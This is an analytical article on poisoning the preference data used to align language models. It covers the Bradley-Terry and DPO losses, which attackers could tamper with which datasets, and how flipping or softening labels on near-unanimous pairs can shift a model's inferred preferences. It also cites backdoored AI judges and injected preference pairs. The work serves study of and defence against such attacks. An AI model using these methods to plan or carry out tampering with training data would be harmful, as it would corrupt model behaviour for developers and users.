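# Targeted manipulation of strongly held preferences in alignment training data

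## What is a strongly held preference in training data, and who could tamper with it?

Language models learn most of what they can do by predicting text. After this training, they can produce false, rude or dangerous answers about as readily as good ones, so developers add a later stage, usually called alignment. Much of this stage uses comparisons, in which a judge, either a person or another model, reads a prompt and two answers and labels the better one. The prompt, answers and label together form a preference pair, and developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs.

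Anyone who can alter those pairs can change the model. This is usually called data poisoning, and in preference data it can be as small as swapping one label without changing the text. Some labels may be more useful to an attacker than others. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a reason to suspect that these are the labels on pairs where almost everybody agrees, because in the standard model of preferences, small changes to near-certain choices can produce large changes in predictions about other choices.

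### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether to mix bleach with ammonia to clean a bathroom. Answer A warns that the mixture gives off poisonous gas, while Answer B recommends mixing the two. Nearly every judge will pick A.

To train on that choice a developer needs numbers, and the usual source is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at

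$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The probability that a judge picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores, which equals the log-odds of that choice. If A scores 3.1 and B scores −1.5, the gap is 4.6 and the probability is 99%. Two similarly sensible cleaning tips might have a gap of 0.2, which gives 55%. Widening the gap from 4.6 to 6.9 adds less than one percentage point, and no finite gap gives 100%.

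In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer with the winning label and $y_l$ the loser. With the scores above, the bleach pair contributes a loss of about 0.01. Swap its label and the loss jumps to 4.6, so training starts to push the two scores back towards each other.

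The developer then trains the language model $\pi$ to produce answers that score well:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new model differs from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the objective above, that its best solution has the form $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers share the prompt, so that term drops out of the score gap, and substitution into the reward model's loss leaves

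$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Both methods use the same Bradley-Terry curve. DPO computes the score gap from the language model's own probabilities, so a large gap requires a large change in those probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 4.6 on the bleach pair means that training has multiplied the starting model's odds of A against B by $e^{46}$, or about $10^{20}$, with the change spread over all the words of both answers.

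### Votes, ratings and fitted gaps

"Strong preference" can mean a lopsided vote, one judge's emphatic rating, or a large gap between two responses' scores in a fitted model. Each comes from a different kind of evidence.

A preference is most clearly strong when many judges compare the same two answers and nearly all choose one. Few alignment datasets have enough judges per pair to show this. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators on each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs. Even a 4–0 vote for answer A is weak evidence of a strong preference, because it doesn't settle whether 80% or 99% of all possible judges would pick A. Four judges drawn at random would all pick A about 41% of the time in the first case and 96% in the second.

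A single annotator can rate a preference as strong even if most others would disagree with it. Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 chat model marked the better answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta turned these ratings into a margin in the reward model's loss, so a "significantly better" pair needs a wider score gap than a "slightly better" pair to reach the same loss.

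The fitted reward gap between two responses is a product of training. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice shows which response an annotator preferred but not how strongly, so standard RLHF relies on the reward model to infer the strength by generalising from other pairs. They try to recover the strength from side signals such as response time. Fast choices often go with strong preferences, though some annotators are simply fast.

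The fitted gaps are quite trustworthy on ordinary data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, checked their reward models' gaps against crowdworkers' choices on held-out pairs, and found that the Bradley-Terry probabilities were very well calibrated for models trained only on helpfulness data. They also found a few comparisons outside the training distribution on which a reward model was confidently wrong. In the worst of them, a person had written two answers to a question about US presidential elections, and the reward model strongly favoured a fluent explanation with subtle errors over an answer that admitted ignorance.

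Agreement among judges and intensity of preference can also differ in principle. If a thousand judges each find one answer slightly better than the other, the vote is unanimous even though nobody feels strongly. A Bradley-Terry model with free scores, fitted to those votes, would still push the gap between the two answers' scores towards infinity. The model uses that single number to represent both agreement and intensity.

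A near-unanimous comparison is a preference pair on which almost all judges agree, or to which a fitted model gives a probability near 0 or 1. One person's rating of "much better" is not enough.

### What the standard datasets record

For most alignment data, nobody has observed the agreement. Three public datasets come up repeatedly in poisoning research, and Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, still used all three as test beds in October 2026:

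- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, holds comparisons of chat replies, roughly 160,000 in the original collection, with one label each from the crowdworker who was holding the conversation.
- UltraFeedback holds 63,967 prompts with four model-written answers each, which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities.
- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) holds 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 forums, with readers' votes deciding the label.

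The HH-RLHF interface let workers say how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest setting and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so a question about bleach counts as much as a matter of taste. The labels are also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports that three experienced lab members relabelled 160 of the pairs, with extra options for "both are good" and "both are bad", and their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some pairs in HH-RLHF must be near-unanimous, but the label alone cannot identify them. They are probably a minority, since *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found low preference strength in most of the preference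 data it examined.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 as its only judge, so it has no annotator votes to show how strong a preference is, but it does keep GPT-4's scores. The binarized version that many developers use for DPO reduces these scores to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt, a loss of information that *Helpful or Safe?* examines. Researchers can still calculate the gap between two answers from the original scores. *VPO* (2024) exponentiates GPT-4's overall scores, which run from 1 to 10, before turning them into target probabilities. This treats a five-point difference as odds of roughly 150 to 1, which is a lot of certainty to draw from one model's scores. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the dataset by the highest-rated chosen answers and found a strong mismatch between the overall scores and the answers' actual quality,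 so some high-confidence labels were bad even without an attacker.

Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* comes closest to a real vote. Its documentation contrasts its "collective" labels with HH-RLHF's "individual" ones, and uses "strongly-held preferences" for pairs in which one comment's score is a large multiple of the other's. However, Reddit readers don't choose between the two comments. They vote each one up or down separately, with the running score in view, and the documentation warns that a high score attracts further votes. The score ratio is also a poor measure of the share of judges who prefer a comment. Under the simplest conversion, which divides one score by the sum of both, a comment with twice the other's score would be preferred by 67% of judges, and a 99% preference would require 99 times the score. The dataset's creators nonetheless suggest that developers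 consider training only on pairs above some ratio, and they got better accuracy on most of their test pairs with a cut-off of two.

### Three ways to change the data, and who could use them

A label flip reverses which answer in an existing pair is marked as better, so the dataset now lists the bleach recommendation as the winner. The dataset's text and size stay the same. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) stress in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that this limits the attacker to comparisons already in the dataset.

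Softening lowers the share of labels that favour an answer without reversing the majority. If 99 of 100 judges chose A and an attacker changes nine of those labels, the share falls to 90%, and the score gap that fits it falls from 4.6 to 2.2. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) let their theoretical attacker set this share anywhere between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that real shares move in steps of $1/m$ when each pair has $m$ labels. With one label per pair, an attacker can only flip the preference completely. But flipping a fraction of the labels across many similar pairs should have much the same effect on a model that generalises across them.

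Injection adds preference pairs that the attacker wrote. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a reward model trained on a mixture of clean and injected pairs strongly favoured the kind of answers marked as preferred in the injected pairs.

Which of these an attacker can use depends on where they sit.

| Attacker | Can see | Can change | Available tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | The prompts and answers in their own queue | Their own labels | Flips, and softening where several people label each pair |
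| User whose ratings the developer collects | Their own chats | The prompt and the rating, but not the answer's text directly | A limited form of injection |
| Supplier of a public dataset | The whole file | The whole file | Flips, softening and injection |
| Whoever has compromised an AI judge | Possibly none of the pairs | The judge's labels or scores | Flips, and softening where scores or repeated labels count |

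Kusaka and colleagues consider the malicious annotator the most realistic of these, though they give that annotator access to the full labelled dataset, which a crowdworker would not normally have. But they may also understate the threat, because HH-RLHF's crowdworkers wrote the prompts as well as the labels. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data when they reviewed their workforce, so the average member of that group supplied around 4% of the labels. Anthropic vetted them mainly on the quality and variety of their conversations and did not filter on agreement with other judges, so a dishonest worker who wrote well would have passed.

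Users can also tamper with preference data, even though the model writes the answers and they only rate them. A user can word a prompt so that the model sometimes gives the answer the user wants, and then upvote that answer. In experiments reported in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), training on such ratings taught models false facts and insecure coding habits.

A dataset supplier has the most freedom to tamper with the data and potentially the widest reach. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would like to reuse public preference data instead of collecting their own. The open chat models Zephyr, Tülu and Notus all used UltraFeedback, so one altered file could have reached all three.

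An attacker could also tamper with preference data indirectly, by compromising the judge model that labels it. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the training data of a model that grades other models' answers. This planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular cue, and tripled the score that the judge gave to the attacker's answers. They tested judges that evaluate finished models, but a judge with the same fault labelling preference pairs would flip preferences wherever the cue appeared, and the developer running it might not know.

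### What the attacker wants, and what counts as leverage

The simplest aim is to reverse one preference, so that the trained model scores the bleach recommendation above the warning by any margin. An attacker has to change more labels when the original vote is near-unanimous. With 100 judges, turning a 99–1 vote into a narrow loss takes 50 changed labels, while a 55–45 vote takes six.

Another attacker may target a comparison that no judge made. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between A and B equals the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B, so tampering with recorded comparisons of A with C and C with B shifts the inferred preference between A and B. Xu and Kankanhalli's sensitivity result concerns this case. Such an attack can succeed without changing the majority preference on any altered pair.

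The broadest aim is to install a behaviour. In *Best-of-Venom*, that behaviour is mentioning a chosen entity with a chosen sentiment. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, it is a whole target policy, and the attacker tries to flip as few preference labels as possible to bring the trained model's answer probabilities within a set distance of the target's.

For any of these aims, the attacker has a poisoning budget, the number or share of training examples they may change, and wants the most movement from it. Write $\theta(D)$ for the parameters that training produces from the clean data $D$, and $\theta(D')$ for the result after $K$ changed labels. Leverage is then

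$$\frac{\|\theta(D')-\theta(D)\|}{K},$$

the distance the trained model moves for each label changed. (An attacker with one target pair in mind would measure the movement of that pair's score gap instead.) The central question is whether leverage is higher when the $K$ labels sit on near-unanimous pairs than when they sit on close ones, with the answers' text and the training method held fixed.

For their attack, Hillel and colleagues chose prompts on which the model was about equally likely to give either answer, rather than prompts on which it was certain. They needed the model to give the false answer often enough for them to rate it, but the training signal weakens once a model gives that answer nearly every time.

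The effect of changing one label depends on how many judges compared each pair. With 100 judges, one changed label moves the vote by one percentage point, whether from 99% to 98% or from 55% to 54%. If there is only one judge, it moves the recorded share from 100% to zero, however lopsided the vote of a larger panel would have been. Xu and Kankanhalli's result is about small changes in a share, whereas each pair in HH-RLHF and binarized UltraFeedback has a single label that an attacker could flip.

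## Why do preference models become sensitive near certainty?

Suppose the bleach question has three answers. Answer $i$ warns about the poisonous gas and suggests a safer cleaner, answer $j$ just says not to do it, and answer $k$ recommends mixing the chemicals. Judges have compared $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $k$, and almost always rejected $k$, but nobody has compared $i$ with $j$. A fitted Bradley-Terry model still gives a probability that $i$ beats $j$, because it gives every answer a score. Xu and Kankanhalli calculated how much this inferred probability changes when the probabilities for the two compared pairs change slightly. In cases like this one, it can change more than twenty times as fast as they do.

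### From two recorded preferences to a third

Score gaps are log-odds and they add up, so the odds themselves multiply. Writing $p_{ij}$ for the probability that $i$ beats $j$,

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}}\cdot\frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(1-p_{ik})(1-p_{kj})}{p_{ik}\,p_{kj}}}.$$

If 99% of judges choose $i$ over $k$, the odds of $i$ beating $k$ are 99 to 1. If 2% choose $k$ over $j$, the odds of $k$ beating $j$ are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 2 to 1 for $i$ over $j$, so the model gives $i$ a 67% chance of beating $j$.

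Differentiating shows how fast the inferred probability moves:

$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{kj}(1-p_{kj})}{(p_{ik}+p_{kj}-2p_{ik}p_{kj}-1)^2} = \frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})}.$$

Xu and Kankanhalli give the first form, and the second rearranges it to make it easier to read. The second form's numerator is largest, at 0.25, when $i$ and $j$ are evenly matched. Its denominator is also 0.25 when $i$ and $k$ are evenly matched, but it shrinks towards zero as the preference for $i$ over $k$ approaches certainty. The derivative therefore cannot exceed 1 if judges split evenly between $i$ and $k$. Its maximum rises to 2.8 if 90% of them choose $i$, to 25 at 99%, and to 250 at 99.9%.

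One near-unanimous comparison is not enough to reach that ceiling. Throughout the table, 99% of judges choose $i$ over $k$, and only the preference between $j$ and $k$ varies.

| Judges who choose $j$ over $k$ | Inferred chance that $i$ beats $j$ | Derivative with respect to $p_{ik}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 25 |
| 98% | 67% | 22 |
| 90% | 92% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 99% | 1.0 |
| 2% | 99.98% | 0.02 |

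Large derivatives require two strong preferences that almost cancel. The bottom row also combines two near-unanimous comparisons, but they point in the same direction. Because $i$ easily beats $k$ and $k$ easily beats $j$, $i$ is far ahead of $j$, and a small change in either gap barely moves the inferred preference.

Replacing the logistic curve with another would not remove the problem. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the derivative can exceed any number under any smooth, symmetric, strictly increasing curve that turns score gaps into probabilities between 0 and 1. Their proof fixes the gap between $i$ and $j$ and lets the preference for $i$ over $k$ approach certainty. Every such curve flattens at its ends, so the denominator goes to zero while the numerator stays constant. With the normal curve that the psychologist Louis Thurstone used for comparisons in 1927, the derivative in the 99%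 and 98% case is 14, compared with 22 for the logistic curve.

### Where the sensitive regions lie

Xu and Kankanhalli call $p_{ij}$ *M-sensitive* to $p_{ik}$ wherever the absolute value of the derivative is greater than $M$. They concentrate on $M>1$, where the inferred probability changes faster than the recorded one. Solving the inequality gives two regions in the square of possible values for $p_{ik}$ and $p_{kj}$:

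- $p_{kj} < \frac{1}{1+M}$ and $p_{ik} > \gamma_0$. Both $i$ and $j$ beat $k$ by a wide margin, like the two warnings about bleach.
- $p_{kj} > 1-\frac{1}{1+M}$ and $p_{ik} < \gamma_0$. Both $i$ and $j$ lose to $k$ by a wide margin, like two dangerous recommendations compared with one good warning.

The boundary depends on the other recorded preference:

$$\gamma_0 = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{(1/p_{kj}-1)/M}-1}{1/p_{kj}-2}.$$

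When $p_{kj}$ is 0.02, the inferred probability changes more than twice as fast as $p_{ik}$ if $p_{ik}$ is above 0.918, and more than ten times as fast if it is above 0.975.

In both regions the unstable preference is the one between $i$ and $j$, which either both beat $k$ or both lose to it. The preference for a safe answer over the dangerous $k$ remains strong. If support for the first warning over the bleach recommendation drops from 99% to 98%, the recommendation still loses badly. This makes the result less alarming than it sounds, but an answer can beat something awful and still be bad. If $j$ were a fluent answer with one harmful mistake, a small error in how strongly $i$ is preferred to $k$ could put $j$ ahead of $i$.

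The total area of the two regions is

$$A(M)=\frac12\ln\frac{M-1}{M+1}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt M}\ln\frac{\sqrt M+1}{\sqrt M-1}.$$

This comes to 7.4% of the square for $M=2$, 1.2% for $M=5$ and 0.3% for $M=10$. For large $M$ the area shrinks roughly as $1/(3M^2)$. Xu and Kankanhalli describe the regions as "not negligible even for fairly large values of M", but their area equals the chance of landing in a sensitive region only if every combination of the two probabilities is equally likely, and there is no reason to expect real preference data to be spread so evenly.

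They also measured how often near-certain probabilities occur by running two public reward models on the 8,552 pairs in HH-RLHF's test set. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model gave the labelled winner a probability of at least 99% on 21% of the pairs. A much smaller model from the OpenAssistant project did so on only 2%, so near-certainty depends heavily on the reward model. A model whose scores are more spread out gives more extreme probabilities. Nemotron also gave the reply that the crowdworker rejected a probability above 95% on 14% of the pairs.

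These figures show that strong preferences are common, at least for Nemotron, but they do not measure how often two strong preferences share a third answer and nearly cancel, as the theorem requires.

### A one per cent error

Xu and Kankanhalli give the example of a dataset in which $p_{ik}=0.99$ and $p_{kj}=0.02$, the values that give the 67% above. The derivative there is about 22. They then imagine two models that learn the second probability exactly but miss the first by 1% in opposite directions, perhaps because of different random seeds or training settings.

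| Learned $p_{ik}$ | Learned $p_{kj}$ | Odds that $i$ beats $k$ | Inferred $p_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.02 | 49 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 99 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.995 |

The paper gives the last row's value first as 0.96 and later as 0.95, but neither follows from its formula. Xu and Kankanhalli's 2025 poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives 0.9951, which is what the formula produces. A lost digit may explain one of the printed values, since the formula gives 0.95 when $p_{ik}$ is 0.999. Both printed values understate the effect. Under one model, $i$ and $j$ are equally preferred, while under the other, $i$ is almost certain to be preferred to $j$.

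However, the two models differ more than "1%" suggests. In the first, one judge in 50 would choose the bleach recommendation over the warning, compared with one in 10,000 in the second. The score gap between $i$ and $k$ is 3.9 in one model and 9.2 in the other, a difference of 5.3 points. The gap between $i$ and $j$ differs by the same amount, so nothing is amplified on the scale of scores. Near certainty, a large difference in score looks like a small difference in probability, and the comparison between $i$ and $j$ reveals it.

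Much therefore depends on how easily training could produce such an error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, averaged over the pairs in the data. This divergence penalises errors near certainty more than errors of the same size near 50%. Fitting 0.51 where the truth is 0.50 adds about 0.0002 to the loss. Where the truth is 0.99, fitting 0.9801 adds 0.003 and fitting 0.9999 adds 0.036, roughly 180 times as much as the error on the close pair. With plenty of judgements per pair, training would therefore tend to correct both of the models in the example.

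Few datasets have many judgements per pair. Fifty judges would unanimously choose $i$ over $k$ about 37% of the time if the true probability were 0.9801, and 99.5% of the time if it were 0.9999. A unanimous vote of fifty therefore fits either model reasonably well, even though their predictions for $i$ and $j$ are completely different.

Xu and Kankanhalli also produced such a reversal in a real reward model, Nemotron. They started from a pair in HH-RLHF in which a cautious reply beat a harmful one. They cut the harmful reply down to a shorter version that was still bad, and added a few words to the cautious reply that barely changed its meaning. The added words lowered Nemotron's probability for the cautious reply over the original harmful one from 99.9% to 98.2%. They lowered its probability for the cautious reply over the shortened harmful one from 95% to 44%, which made the harmful reply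 the preferred one.

This is a real failure, but the Bradley-Terry formula did not cause it. Converting the probabilities back into scores shows that the added words lowered the cautious reply's score by about 3.3 points. The reward model had reacted strongly to a minor rewording, which was hard to see in the first comparison because the cautious reply was so far ahead. This is also a single example that the researchers wrote for the purpose, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

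### When the only link is a third answer

In all these cases, the model infers the preference between $i$ and $j$ only from their comparisons with $k$. Statisticians have long known that such inference is fragile. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that estimated scores may become unstable when comparisons are sparse or poorly connected.

Even a modest number of direct comparisons between $i$ and $j$ greatly reduces this sensitivity. Suppose that as many judges compare $i$ with $j$ as compare each of them with $k$, and that 67% of them choose $i$. If the recorded preference for $i$ over $k$ drops from 0.99 to 0.9801, refitting the three scores moves the probability that $i$ beats $j$ from 0.67 to 0.66. Without the direct comparisons, it would have fallen to 0.50. The direct comparisons largely determine the fitted gap between $i$ and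 $j$ because a close vote between two answers provides much more information about that gap than two lopsided votes against a third answer.

Something like the fragile case occurs in practice. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Both votes were surprise losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

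Alignment datasets differ from leaderboards, which compare the same few dozen models repeatedly. Binarized UltraFeedback, for example, has only one pair of answers per prompt, so no third answer to the same prompt links two others. A reward model trained on it connects answers by learning from thousands of prompts which features of a text tend to win. It might prefer the fuller warning about bleach because fuller explanations won on other prompts. This gives it more information about $i$ and $j$ than the three-answer model has, but it also means that changing one comparison can affect the scores of answers to unrelated prompts. The formula for $p_{ij}$ holds for any scores the network assigns, but it can't predict which scores will change when the data change, because it treats the two recorded probabilities as if each could change independently.

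Pukdee and colleagues identify the same two factors, the margins between answers and the connections between comparisons, as the main influences on how much data a model needs. But they find that wide margins make scores easier to learn. This need not conflict with Xu and Kankanhalli's theorem, since the pair that becomes unstable there has a narrow margin. The finding suggests that strong preferences are not generally a weakness.

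### Dogs, cats and birds

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether the sensitivity appears in trained language models, since a language model is not a Bradley-Terry model even if developers train it with a loss based on one. They used invented preferences about three animals. Each training example asked which of two animals the model preferred, with one answer marked as chosen and the opposite answer as rejected. They varied the wording with 20 question templates and 30 answer templates.

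The datasets compared three animals, labelled 1, 2 and 3. In every dataset, 99% of the comparisons between 1 and 2 favoured 1. The share favouring 2 over 3 varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no example compared 1 with 3. The researchers repeated this for all six ways of assigning dog, cat and bird to the labels, in case the starting model already had a favourite. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, on each dataset with three random seeds. Then they asked each trained model to choose between animals 1 and 3, and between 2 and 3, 200 times each, and counted the answers.

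After fairly small changes in the training data, the models went from almost never choosing 1 over 3 to almost always choosing it. Some models with the same learned preference between 2 and 3 also differed widely on 1 and 3. Zephyr-7B-alpha, another open chat model, showed similar shifts. When the researchers changed the fixed share from 99% to 50%, the preference between 1 and 3 roughly tracked the preference between 2 and 3, and the sensitivity was less prominent.

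Xu and Kankanhalli admit that some of the large shifts fell outside the regions where their theory predicts them. They suspect that biases in the language models and difficulties in optimisation are responsible. They argue that the mismatch does not contradict their conclusions, because the analysis depends only on the probabilities a model ends up with. This is a sound defence of the theorem, which is algebra, but a weaker defence of the experiment, which was meant to check that the theorem describes what happens in language models.

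The design also gave few chances to detect the predicted effect, because nearly all of it falls within the first of the twenty steps. In that step, the share favouring animal 2 over animal 3 rises from 0 to 0.05, and a Bradley-Terry model that matched the datasets exactly would go from a 0% preference for animal 1 over animal 3 to 84%. By the next step it would be at 92%, and beyond a share of about 0.09 the inferred preference would change more slowly than the share itself. A grid with many points between 0 and 0.05 would have been a much better test.

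The abrupt swings may also come from how DPO turns preferences into written answers. The theorem is about Bradley-Terry probabilities, but the experiment counted the answers that the models wrote, and under DPO the two can differ greatly. The experiment used $\beta = 0.1$. To fit a 60% preference at that setting, DPO has to multiply the starting odds of the two answers by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. A model that began with even odds and fitted the data fully would write the favoured answer 98% of the time, compared with 2% if the preference for that answer were 40%. A shift in the labels from 40% to 60% could therefore cause an abrupt swing even if no comparison were near-unanimous. One pass through the data may not take training that far, but the effect could help explain sharp changes outside the predicted regions.

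The runs with the fixed share at 50% are more convincing than the swings. If animals 1 and 2 have equal scores, they should fare equally well against animal 3, and they roughly did. When 1 is far ahead of 2, their results against 3 should differ, and they did. This supports the claim that score gaps add up in a trained language model, at least for three animals and very simple questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with real preference data.

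### Intransitive preferences and absent attackers

The derivation assumes that people's preferences can be put on a single scale. This assumption is stricter than ruling out cycles in which judges prefer $i$ to $k$, $k$ to $j$, and $j$ to $i$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition: Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of comparisons only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop.

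In the bleach example, the log-odds are 4.6 for $i$ over $k$ and −3.9 for $k$ over $j$. The three log-odds must sum to zero, so those for $j$ over $i$ must be −0.7, which is the 67% preference for $i$ again. But if a developer asked judges directly, 60% might choose the curt warning $j$, perhaps because it is quicker to read. No set of scores could then match all three votes. As Pukdee and colleagues show, training would settle on the closest compromise, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the pair $i$ and $j$ never appears, the fitted 67% adds nothing to the loss, however wrong it is. Xu and Kankanhalli accept that human preferences can be intransitive and that their results do not apply in that case.

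Their sensitivity result is therefore a statement about what a fitted model infers, which may differ from what people want even before anyone tampers with the data. They draw a trade-off from it: developers can represent very strong preferences and accept less stable predictions elsewhere, or weaken those preferences for the sake of stability. They suggest that the first choice may suit a model meant only to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and the second a general-purpose model. (They also find that models of rankings with three or more answers have smaller sensitive regions.)

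Xu and Kankanhalli consider changes caused by random seeds, training settings and shifts in the data, not by an attacker. They mention malicious use only in their ethics statement, as a possibility. Their theorem has no poisoning budget and does not quantify how much poisoning it would take to move $p_{ik}$ from 0.99 to 0.9801.

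## Does changing a near-unanimous comparison move the model more than changing a close one?

When 100 judges compare a pair of answers, changing one label moves the fitted probability by one percentage point, whether the vote was 99–1 or 50–50. By that measure, an attacker gains nothing extra by targeting a near-unanimous comparison. But the score gap between the two answers falls by 0.70 when the vote was 99–1 and by only 0.04 when it was 50–50. Because the gaps between other answers can depend on this one, the larger fall can change comparisons that nobody tampered with.

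### One vote in a hundred

When $w$ of $n$ judges choose the first of two answers, the Bradley-Terry gap that fits their votes is $\ln\frac{w}{n-w}$. The table shows how this gap changes when one vote moves from the first answer to the second.

| Votes | Gap before | Gap after one flip | Change | $\frac{1}{np(1-p)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
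| 99–1 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| 100–0 | infinite | 4.60 | infinite | infinite |

The last column is the usual approximation. With $p$ for the winner's share, the gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and its slope is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$. One flip changes $p$ by $1/n$, so the gap changes by roughly

$$\frac{1}{np(1-p)}.$$

The formula works well for close votes but overstates the effect at 99–1 by almost half. It uses the slope at the starting point, but the slope gets gentler as the flip moves the vote away from certainty. By 98–2, the slope has already halved, to 0.51 per vote.

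The attacker can also make a near-unanimous comparison unanimous. Flipping the one dissenting label in a 99–1 vote makes the fitted gap infinite.

The expression $\frac{1}{np(1-p)}$ is also the statistical variance of the fitted gap, so a gap that one label can easily move is one that the votes estimate imprecisely. Its standard error is about 1.0 at 99–1 and 0.2 at 50–50. One flip therefore moves the gap by 0.7 standard errors at 99–1, against 0.2 at a tie. That is still an advantage for the attacker, but much less than the eighteenfold difference in how far the raw gap moves. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives a bound on the score errors of a reward network that contains the same factor, $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, and advises developers to compare answers that are close in reward.

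### Softening is cheap and reversal is expensive

Only the first few flips have a large effect. On a 99–1 pair, one flip reduces the gap from 4.6 to 3.9, but reaching a tie takes 49 flips. Those 49 flips reduce the gap by an average of 0.09 each, only about twice the effect of one flip on an evenly split pair.

An attacker can therefore reverse a preference most easily where the judges were divided. Near-unanimous pairs are better targets for an attacker who wants to change a gap without changing any majority. Whether weakening a preference in this way is useful depends on what else the size of the gap affects.

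### Two flips and a third answer

Softening is most useful in a case like the three answers about bleach. Suppose each recorded pair has 100 votes, and the full warning $i$ beats the dangerous recommendation $k$ by 99–1 while the curt warning $j$ beats $k$ by 98–2. With no votes between $i$ and $j$, the inferred chance that $i$ beats $j$ is 0.67, as before. Flipping one vote between $i$ and $k$ makes both results 98–2, so the inferred preference between $i$ and $j$ becomes a tie. Flipping a second makes the result between $i$ and $k$ 97–3, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ falls to 0.40.

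Two flips can also reverse the order in a pair of close votes. If $i$ beats $k$ by 60–40 and $j$ beats $k$ by 59–41, flipping two of $i$'s votes puts $i$ one vote behind $j$ instead of one vote ahead. But the inferred preference for $i$ over $j$ only falls from 0.51 to 0.49.

That comparison makes close votes look too easy to reverse, because they start nearly level. A fairer one starts with the same inferred chance as before, 0.67, that $i$ beats $j$. This is the case if $i$ beats $k$ by 67–33 while $j$ and $k$ tie at 50–50. The attacker then needs 18 flips to reverse the order and 27 to reach 0.40, whereas two flips were enough for both before.

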